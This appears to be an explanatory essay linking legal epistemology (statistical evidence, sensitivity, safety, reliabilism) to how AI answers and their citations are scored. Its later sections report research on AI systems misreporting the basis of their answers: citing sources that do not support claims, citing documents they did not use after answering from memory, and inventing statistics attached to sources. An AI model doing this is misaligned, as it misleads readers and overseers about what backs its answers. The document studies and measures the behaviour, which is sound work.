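Enoch and colleagues focus instead on what the court would have done if the facts had been different. They call a belief sensitive when the person would probably not have held it if it were false, and they apply the same test to verdicts. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have found against Blue. But Blue would still have owned 80 per cent of the buses, so a court relying on market share would have reached the same verdict.

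The same difference appears outside court. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket does not know from the odds alone that it has lost, but does know after reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if misprints and the initial odds leave the same one-in-a-million chance of error. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number.

Enoch and colleagues do not conclude that courts should insist on knowledge. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. One system convicts only when it has knowledge or something like it, while the other lacks this virtue but convicts fewer innocent people. They think that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Their case against statistical evidence is practical:

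1. The law should give people a reason to obey it.
2. It does so only if the chance of punishment depends on what a person does.
3. A spectator's choice has almost no effect on the percentage of gatecrashers.
4. If courts rely on that percentage, he has little legal reason to pay.

Suppose entry costs £10 and the fine is £100. If the court relies on the crowd statistic, it will fine John either way, so paying for entry costs him another £10. If it relies on a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time, he loses £80 on average by sneaking in and £30 by paying. John therefore has a good reason to pay if the court relies on a fairly unreliable witness, but not if it relies on a 99 per cent statistic.

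Enoch and colleagues accept that where such incentives are absent or outweighed, their account gives courts no practical reason to reject the statistics. They also acknowledge that courts accept evidence of motive without much worry, even though a person's motive exists before he decides what to do.

Sensitivity is also questionable as a requirement for knowledge. In an example from Ernest Sosa (1999), a man drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this, even though he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down.

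The value of sensitivity to an overseer depends on which errors matter. Suppose that 95 of 100 bridges are open and 5 are closed. One model answers "open" every time. Another reads an inspection notice for each bridge but misreads one notice in twenty. Both are right about 95 per cent of the time, but the first model gets all five closed bridges wrong, while the second usually gets all five right and reports about five open bridges as closed. Someone planning a lorry's route should prefer the second model.

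A model's memory can be sensitive to some facts and not others. If the bridge had opened in 1932, the training text would probably have given 1932, and so would the model. But if the bridge closed after training, the model will still answer "open".

### Safety from error

Pritchard (2018), in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice*, thinks the problem with statistical evidence is that a verdict based on it could easily have been wrong. He measures how easily by how little would have to change for the error to occur, not by the error's probability. He calls a finding safe if it could not easily have been wrong.

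He illustrates the difference with two hidden bombs. One will explode if certain numbers come up in the next lottery draw. The other will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. The odds are 14 million to one in both cases. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb much riskier, because it would go off if a few balls fell differently. His argument then continues:

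1. Courts should not find against a defendant if they could easily be wrong.
2. Even if Blue owns 90 per cent of the buses, another company's bus could easily have been on that road.
3. Market share alone is therefore not enough.
4. Reliable testimony that the bus was blue changes this, because a mistake would now require something far-fetched, such as a rival painting its bus blue.

The fourth step is convincing only if the witness is excellent. A witness who confuses colours a fifth of the time could be wrong simply because the light was poor, without any conspiracy. Safety therefore doesn't explain why people accept the testimony of a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time but refuse to rely on an 80 per cent market share.

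The bomb example is also less persuasive if the odds really are identical, because someone living beside either bomb would be equally likely to die. Pritchard points out that people often judge risk by how easily they think something could happen, but he also reports that they underestimate the danger of driving compared with taking a train. This suggests that such judgements can be a poor guide to actual danger.

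Sensitivity and safety can lead to different rules for DNA evidence. Enoch and colleagues treat a DNA match as sensitive because, if the defendant had not committed the crime, investigators would probably not have found his DNA at the scene. Pritchard imagines a match with a 14-million-to-one chance of error and would still require independent evidence if a coincidence could easily have happened. Enoch and Spectre, two of the defenders of the incentive argument, question whether safety has much value in law at all in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

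### Is the reluctance a mistake?

Some philosophers think courts should get over their discomfort with statistical evidence. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, argues that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use it. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, and courts that refuse good statistics while accepting weak testimony will make more mistakes.

Nineteenth-century lawyers had already considered this view. Smith, in *Against Legal Probabilism*, quotes Thomas Starkie's complaint of 1824 that convicting on any finite probability would mean sacrificing an innocent man "for the sake of punishing the rest". But any court that convicts on fallible evidence will sometimes convict an innocent person, so Starkie's complaint applies to eyewitness testimony as well.

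If 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard and nobody can tell which one did not, a court that refuses to convict on that statistic alone avoids punishing one innocent man but frees 99 killers. Ross (2022), in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, points out that an extra requirement for conviction does not normally increase false convictions, because it only reduces the cases in which a court may convict. It does lead to more false acquittals. An overseer who rejects every AI answer that lacks a good basis similarly accepts fewer false answers but also loses some true ones.

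Courts have occasionally accepted statistics when nothing better was available. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the same harmful drug, and the plaintiff could not show whose product had injured her. California's highest court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Under this rule, in the bus example, Blue would pay 80 per cent of each claim and Red would pay 20 per cent instead of nothing.

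The reluctance therefore seems justified in some cases but not as a general rule. Statistics that ignore a person's conduct are a bad basis for punishing him if others will learn that their conduct makes no difference. But how an overseer scores answers about when a bridge opens has no effect on when it opens. Where nothing like deterrence is involved, the main questions are how many errors there will be and who will suffer from them.

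### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) provides a reason to accept the model's answer. According to his theory, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, which means it tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight is such a process, while wishful thinking and guessing are not. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. On this view, a memory that is right 95 times in 100 could be a good basis even if the model cannot say where it learned the date.

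Goldman added that processes that work on earlier beliefs, such as memory and reasoning, need to give true results only when their inputs are true. A model could therefore recall its training text perfectly and still give many wrong dates because the text was wrong.

Laurence BonJour (1980) argued that reliability is not enough, using the case of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. The power leads Norman to believe that the president is in New York. His belief is true but seems unreasonable. The objection is less of a problem for an overseer who has tested the model, because the test results are evidence that its answers are usually true. It is a serious problem for someone who sees a single confident answer from an untested model.

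### Reliable as what kind of process?

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed a different objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). The process behind any answer belongs to many types at once, and these types may have different success rates. For example, when the model gives the date of a small rural bridge, it is answering a factual question, recalling a date and recalling a fact about an obscure structure.

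Suppose the tests covered 1,000 bridges, and the model was right about 891 of the 900 famous ones and 59 of the 100 obscure ones. Its overall score was 95 per cent, but its score on obscure bridges was only 59 per cent. An overseer who relies on the overall score will trust the model's answer about the rural bridge far too much.

Lawyers call this difficulty the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom police caught at a New York airport with 427.4 grams of heroin. An expert used seizures from 117 other Nigerian smugglers to calculate a 99 per cent chance that he had brought in at least 2,090.2 grams on earlier trips. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody thought statistics about toll collectors would help estimate how much he had smuggled.

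One common rule is to choose the narrowest group with reliable statistics. This rule favours "obscure bridges" over "bridges", but it cannot settle every case, because two equally narrow groups may have different statistics. Narrower groups also provide less data. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test questions right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 93 and 96 per cent. If it gets 19 of 20 right, the corresponding range is 75 to almost 100 per cent.

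Juan Comesaña (2006) proposed describing a belief-forming process by the evidence on which the belief rests. An overseer using this approach would keep separate scores for answers based on archive records, unsourced web pages and memory. The proposal leaves open how broadly to describe the evidence, since "an archive record" could mean any record or only those from one careless clerk. Under this proposal, though, even someone who cares only about reliability may need to know an answer's basis.

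The reference class problem also applies to witnesses. A nervous witness who gives a detailed description belongs both to the group of nervous witnesses and to the group of witnesses who give detailed descriptions. The problem therefore cannot by itself justify preferring witnesses to statistics.

### Gettier cases

A good basis can also lead to a true answer by luck. Edmund Gettier showed this in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers agree that it is not knowledge.

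The bridge example can also become a Gettier case. Suppose a model reads a careful record about a different bridge with the same name, and by coincidence both opened in 1931. The model's answer is true and comes from a generally reliable archive. A test of provenance would correctly show that the model used the record. To find the mistake, an overseer would have to check whether the record was about the right bridge.

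### If the answer is already true, what does its basis add?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces this question to Plato's *Meno*. In that dialogue, Socrates observes that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. Some philosophers conclude that the value of a true belief "swamps" any further value in how someone came to hold it. The argument has three steps:

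1. A reliable process is valuable only because it tends to produce true beliefs.
2. Once a belief is true, having come from something that tends to produce truth makes it no better.
3. A true belief from a reliable process is therefore no better than a true belief from a guess.

Linda Zagzebski compared this to coffee. A good cup of espresso tastes no better because it came from a reliable machine.

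Plato replied that knowledge is tied down, so we are less likely to lose it. A traveller who is only guessing may turn back when the road seems to go the wrong way. This matters to an overseer if someone may challenge the answer later, because a person with the archive record can check the challenge against it.

Other philosophers say that a true belief is better when it comes from the believer's own ability, just as a skilful shot in archery is better than a lucky one. This difference may matter when deciding whom to praise, but an overseer who only wants correct dates can ignore it.

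Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson (2009) gave the more useful reply that a reliable process makes future true beliefs more likely. A model that got the year 1931 from a process that is right 95 per cent of the time will probably be right about the next bridge if it uses the same process. If it guessed among fifty plausible years, its chance of being right next time is 2 per cent. So even when an overseer already knows an answer is true, they have a reason to care about its basis, provided the model will answer more questions in the same way.

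The swamping argument also depends on the assumption that the answer is true, which is usually what an overseer is trying to find out. Suppose 1,000 answers arrive, half from the reliable process and half from guessing. An overseer who cannot tell them apart and accepts them all will accept about 515 false answers. An overseer who knows the basis of each answer can accept just the 500 from the reliable process, of which about 25 will be false. Doing so also means rejecting about 10 guesses that were right.

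This benefit comes entirely from the link between basis and accuracy. Enoch, Fisher and Spectre, in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, compare the pursuit of knowledge in court to making a lecture entertaining. Entertainment may help students learn, but then learning is the reason to provide it. By the same reasoning, an overseer who already has the correct date should not lower the score because the model guessed it, unless the score is also meant to predict or influence the model's later answers.

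## How is support for an AI answer scored?

Readers can often open the sources an AI system cites and check whether they support the answer, though they usually can't see how the system arrived at it. Most automated citation checks measure support by comparing answers with their cited sources on a large scale.

### The standard procedure

A support check usually has three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, which may be whole sentences or smaller statements.
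2. Pair each claim with the passages it cites.
3. Ask a judge whether those passages back the claim.

The judge can be a person, a general language model with written instructions, or an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Suppose the archive record reads "The bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1931." An entailment model should accept the claim "The bridge opened in 1931" but reject "The bridge opened in 1931 after long delays", because the record contains nothing about delays.

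The usual standard for the third step is Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS, which is the "According to" test already used on the bridge answers. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write the automatic version as a formula:

r_i = NLI(C_i, R_i)

Here R_i is the i-th sentence of the answer, and C_i is the joined text of all the passages it cites. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task that entailment models perform. The rating r_i is 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if it doesn't.

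### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claim. The table shows both scores for a four-sentence answer about the bridge.

| Sentence | Cited sources | What the sources contain | Full support? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Archive record, tourist leaflet | The record gives the date; the leaflet gives only the length | Yes | 1 of 2 |
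| It cost £80,000 and replaced a ferry. | Council accounts, newspaper | The accounts give the cost; the newspaper mentions the ferry | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It closed for repairs in 1962. | Guidebook | A description of the bridge, with no mention of repairs | No | 0 of 1 |
| It reopened the following year. | None | | No | None to count |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations are useful, so citation precision is 60 per cent. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 55 per cent here.

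Neither figure depends on whether the answer is true. The misled system's answer of "1913" would score as well as "1931". The bridge may really have closed in 1962 and reopened in 1963.

The result depends on how the scorer divides the answer. If the cost and the ferry count as separate claims, three of five claims have support and recall rises to 60 per cent. The judge also needs to see the surrounding text, because nobody can check "It reopened the following year" without knowing what "it" refers to and which year came before.

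Precision depends on how the scorer treats partial support. Under one common rule, a citation counts only if the sentence is fully supported and the citation either supports it alone or is necessary for that support. If the answer left out the newspaper, the council accounts would score zero, even though they still confirm the cost. Xu and colleagues object that such a citation helps the reader and may be the best one available. They also object that even a poor source gets full marks if it backs the claim. In their example, a system cites the script of a science-fiction film to explain inertia.

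Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed AIS in 2021 as a standard for human raters. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues automated the scoring of recall and precision in a benchmark called ALCE. On one of its question sets, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. That year, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check four search engines that write answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. The citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

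### Results for search and research systems

More recent figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. Long answers are less likely to be fully supported, because a single unsupported statement is enough to leave an answer without full support. If each statement independently has a 90 per cent chance of support, an answer with ten statements has a 35 per cent chance of full support.

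In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited public search engines and deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For each answer, they made two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources a language model judged to support it. Comparing the grids can reveal a statement that cites a source that doesn't support it when another listed source does.

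Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across the systems. No listed source supported 74.6 per cent of the statements in You.com's deep research reports and 97.5 per cent of those in Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of at least 40 per cent unless very few of its statements had citations, so it may partly reflect errors by the judge. When people judged 100 of the judge's roughly 80,000 cases themselves, the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's was only 0.62.

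Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked every citation in three ways: whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
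| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a citation will nearly always find a real page, and usually a relevant one, but the page often won't contain the facts it is cited for.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. The scoring method may also contribute. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report that cites less often would score worse even if the writer meant each citation to cover only one sentence.

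A model's cited claims seem to be supported more often when it is given more of each source. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. When it was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45 to 58 per cent. The share at 1,500 characters was also 58 per cent when Chaganti replaced the model's search with the papers that human researchers had cited on the same question. But the model cited about 60 per cent of those papers when it was given them and only about 40 per cent when it had to search, so a good support score doesn't show that a system found the right sources.

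Checking that a source exists is an even weaker test. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told three models to cite an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for every clinical claim. Of the 577 different identifiers Claude Opus 4.6 produced, only 15.3 per cent belonged to clinically relevant papers. Another 78.9 per cent belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, which would still pass a check that the source exists.

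*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that when AI agents answered biomedical research questions, 13.0 per cent of their PubMed citations and 20.3 per cent of their clinical trial citations did not support the claim at all. Of all citations, 28.1 per cent gave partial support. Counting the weakest of these as failures would raise the overall failure rate from about 13 to about 25 per cent.

All these figures also depend on how good the judge is. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models as judges on a deliberately difficult set of citations, of which 18.4 per cent supported the facts. The judges' F1 scores for identifying the citations that did ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between judges were within the margin of error.

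An imperfect judge can still give a reasonable average. Suppose 60 of 100 citations support their claims, and the judge gets 10 per cent of the supporting citations and 10 per cent of the others wrong. It will accept 54 of the supporting citations and 4 of the others, for a total of 58, which is close to the true 60. But 10 of its verdicts will be wrong, and those errors matter much more to someone checking a single answer.

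### Which part of the system made the mistake?

A deep research agent often consists of several models. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A low score for the final report doesn't show which model needs fixing.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each component's output with the material that component received. They look for four kinds of mistake, which the bridge can illustrate:

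- **Hallucination:** the orchestrator writes that the bridge cost £80,000, but nothing in its notes supports this.
- **Uncited input:** the cost is in the notes, but without a citation.
- **Uncited output:** the notes cite the council accounts, but the orchestrator drops the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the orchestrator combines two cited notes and keeps only one of the citations.

They applied this method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most mistakes in the final report were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95 per cent of the mistakes in the final report were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not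 contain it.

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8 per cent of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9 per cent, but Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the method works backwards from the report and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a cost and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

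Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. In one, they replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages. In the other, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised citation recall from about 65 to about 70 per cent without making the reports noticeably worse. The improvement in recall is only slightly larger than the standard errors of three to four points, so it could partly be due to chance. Precision rose from 88 to 94 per cent with the extracts and to 91 per cent with the instruction.

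### Claims that come from the user or from memory

Some sentences in an answer don't need a citation. For example, if a user asks why a bridge replaced a ferry, the answer may begin by repeating that the bridge replaced the ferry. Xu and colleagues therefore first identify whether each statement comes from the retrieved passages, the user's question, an earlier part of the answer, or the model's parametric memory. They rate the citations only for statements from the retrieved passages and mark the rest "not applicable".

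Human annotators sorted the statements in 1,200 answers by source. They attributed 87.0 per cent to the retrieved passages, 9.3 per cent to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1 per cent to the model's memory and 0.6 per cent to the user. One statement in the memory group gave the chemical formula of phenol, although the passages mentioned only its molar mass.

This avoids penalising a system for failing to cite a passage that doesn't exist, but it also means that claims from memory can't lower the score. If none of the retrieved passages mentioned the bridge's reopening, the fourth sentence of the example would count as memory, and excluding it from the calculation would raise citation recall from 50 to 67 per cent. That is sensible for comparing how well systems place their citations. An overseer who wants to know how much of the answer has support should still count the sentence, because the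 reader has nothing to check it against.

The annotators also worked only from the text. They attributed a statement to the model's memory if its content appeared nowhere else, so a date the model produced from memory would count as retrieved if the archive record also contained it. The categories therefore describe where a reader can find the information, which may differ from where the model got it.

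CiteEval rates the remaining statements from 1 to 5 instead of using the yes-or-no verdict, and the rating accounts for missing, redundant and unreliable sources. Its automatic ratings correlated with human ratings of individual statements at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for AIS-style recall. Part of this advantage is unsurprising because the human raters followed CiteEval's own guidelines.

Xu and colleagues also calculate a second score that ignores statements without citations, because users of commercial products normally see only the cited sources. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited about 13 per cent of the pages its searches returned, and Grok about 2 per cent. The choice of score can make a large difference. LongCite-9B, a model trained to give citations, scored 0.84 when only cited statements were counted, but 0.56 when uncited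 statements that needed a citation were also counted.

### True answers with the wrong evidence

*RAG-X* (2026) examined a system that answers questions about medical guidelines. In 33.9 per cent of cases, the search step missed the answer but the model still gave a confident response that looked correct. *RAG-X* calls these "lucky guesses", although some probably came from what the model had learned in training.

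In law, a true answer with the wrong citation can be a serious problem, because a lawyer has to show a court the authority for a claim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They first judged whether each response was correct, and then sorted the correct ones by their citations:

- A grounded response cites a source that supports it.
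- A misgrounded response cites a source that does not support it.
- An ungrounded response has no citation for its key claims.

For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but a response that supports this by citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination, just like a false statement of law. They count an ungrounded response only as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

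By this definition, the three tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions. LexisNexis's tool gave correct and grounded responses to 65 per cent of them, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, did so for 42 per cent. These were versions from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new one soon afterwards. The combined hallucination rate is useful to a lawyer who needs both the right law and the right case, but less useful to a client who only wants to know what the law is, because it counts false answers together with true ones that have bad citations.

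The legal standard is also stricter than an entailment check because the source must be good law. In one response, LexisNexis's tool cited a real, still valid case but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. An entailment model might have found that the response agreed with the passage.

A clinical system can also err by presenting real evidence about the wrong drug. Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X helps with a disease, and the search finds a trial of drug Y. The system answers that "40 per cent of patients in a trial improved" and cites that trial. The sentence matches the source, but the doctor will think it is about drug X.

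*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) measured how often models attribute one drug's results to another. Under the conditions most likely to cause this error, rates ranged from 8 to 87 per cent across 13 models, and models with extra medical training reached 86.7 per cent. In a RAG system already in use, the rate was 7.8 per cent across 740 drug-disease pairs and 13.6 per cent for recently approved drugs. When the researchers removed the specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped making this error but made up claims instead.

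An additional check of whether the evidence concerned the drug in the question found 98.7 per cent of these errors, and 97.0 per cent of the answers it flagged contained one. This suggests that support scoring can catch the mistake if each claim names the drug it is about. If the claim "40 per cent of patients on drug X improved" is shortened to "40 per cent of patients improved", the trial of drug Y appears to support it.

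### Citing while writing, before writing or afterwards

A system can produce its citations at three different points. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, describe them as follows:

- **While writing:** the model generates the answer and its citations together.
- **Before writing:** the model first selects the evidence and then writes an answer from it.
- **Afterwards:** a language model or search program looks for passages that match a finished answer.

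The first method is the simplest and fastest. The other two often need several extra calls to a language model, although a search program can add citations afterwards with little computation.

Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark to test the first method. Each question came with about 20 documents, and the researchers already knew which ones contained the evidence, so they didn't need a judge. They scored citations separately for correct answers, because no citation can support an answer that the documents contradict.

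When a single document was enough, most models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it almost every time. When a question required a chain of facts, models often cited too few documents. For example, a model asked when there was a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo might need to cite one document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital and another that reports a coup there. On one set of such questions, GPT-5.2's correct answers cited 87.0 per cent of the necessary evidence, compared with 14.1 per cent for those of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model.

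None of the three methods guarantees that the cited passage produced the claim, since even a model that selects a passage first may write the date from memory. Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark requires models to cite the relevant documents even when they could answer from memory, so the system that adds citations after writing its answer would get full marks on a test like this.

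## Did the model use the source it cites?

Wallat and colleagues would call the late-citing system's citation of the archive record correct, because the record supports the answer, but not faithful, because the date came from memory. They suggest two ways to check for faithfulness. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, a model that cites faithfully should change its statement or switch to other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context, the model should keep the same citations as long as its answer stays the same.

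Wallat and colleagues ran the test with irrelevant text. Other researchers have since changed the facts instead, and the two approaches give very different rates of unfaithful citation.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

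1. The model receives a question with five passages and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, usually a few words long, and add it to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers the same question again, now with the altered passage in its context.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model cites the altered passage for it.

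One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model again named Carl Weathers and cited the Nixon passage along with the two passages it had cited before.

When the altered passage came from an unrelated question, the model cited it in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 per cent (273 of 476) for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55 per cent (290 of 525) for passages it had cited for something else.

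The 57 per cent figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It excludes cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Counting those as cases without an unfaithful citation lowers the rate to 39 per cent (273 of 702).

A model can also fail this test without answering from memory. In the *Rocky* example, it may have read the name in one of the original passages and then cited every passage that contained that name. van Dort and Heuss found a process in a smaller model that could have this effect. The model's decision to cite a document relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and ran in parallel with producing the answer.

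Another difficulty is that a planted phrase can turn a passage into a real source. Suppose the researchers add "opened in 1931" to a tourist leaflet about the bridge. The leaflet now gives the date, so citing it is reasonable. The same words at the end of a Nixon speech would not refer to the bridge. This may partly explain why relevant passages attracted so many more citations than unrelated ones.

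Wallat and colleagues checked for this by giving the model only the altered passage. The model reproduced the phrase in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per cent when it received passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages were therefore probably not adequate sources. But the check is rough, since the model usually failed to reproduce the phrase even from the passages it had cited.

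### Subtracting what happens without the phrase

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They pointed out that a model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted phrase. To measure the effect of the phrase itself, they subtracted that rate:

effect = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | no phrase planted)

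How much this matters depends on where the phrase goes:

- **A retrieved passage that the model did not cite:** removing the phrase restores the original context exactly, so the model gives its original answer again. The rate to subtract is zero.
- **A passage swapped in from another question:** Khan and Bhuyan had to measure this rate. The models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2 per cent.
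- **A passage that the model already cited for another sentence:** if the scorer accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, the rate to subtract is 100 per cent.

The last case shows how misleading an uncorrected figure can be. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases, an apparent unfaithful citation rate of 84 per cent. But it cited the same passage in all 69 cases without the planted phrase, so the phrase does not explain those citations. Wallat and colleagues looked for the citation on the same statement, so this problem does not explain their 55 per cent.

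Khan and Bhuyan's main measure used passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

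They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. The table gives the share of claims for which the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
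| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages. About one in seven of the original model's citations moved on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and about one in eleven moved on QAMPARI.

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, although the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. This is to be expected, because the reward doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong source when its answer is right.

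The experiment could still have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which would halve the rate on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth, an improvement that large was impossible because the rate was already below 3 per cent. The agents normally run their own searches, but here they all had to use the same five passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42 per cent of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30 per cent for the original model, so the two models were not always tested on the same claims.

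### Changing the fact in the document

Abbas and colleagues used the other approach, the one that would change the bridge's opening date in the archive record from 1931 to 1940. They call it counterfactual value substitution:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers find a year or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
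3. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages. By default, a new year is 18 to 40 years from the true one.
4. The model answers the question again.
5. If it gives the false value, the researchers count the claim as coming from the context. If it repeats the original value, they count the claim as coming from memory. They generally discard answers that give neither value.

For example, when the passages said that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, one model repeated that date and cited them. The answer was wrong, but the model had used its sources. When the passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two passages that did not support it.

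The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions each. In the model names, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
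| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

In the four largest models, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the context. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether the model used a document.

Abbas and colleagues next asked whether an entailment model, the usual tool for scoring support, could pick out the claims that came from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random memory claim as more suspicious than a random context claim. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55, no better than chance, and three others did little better.

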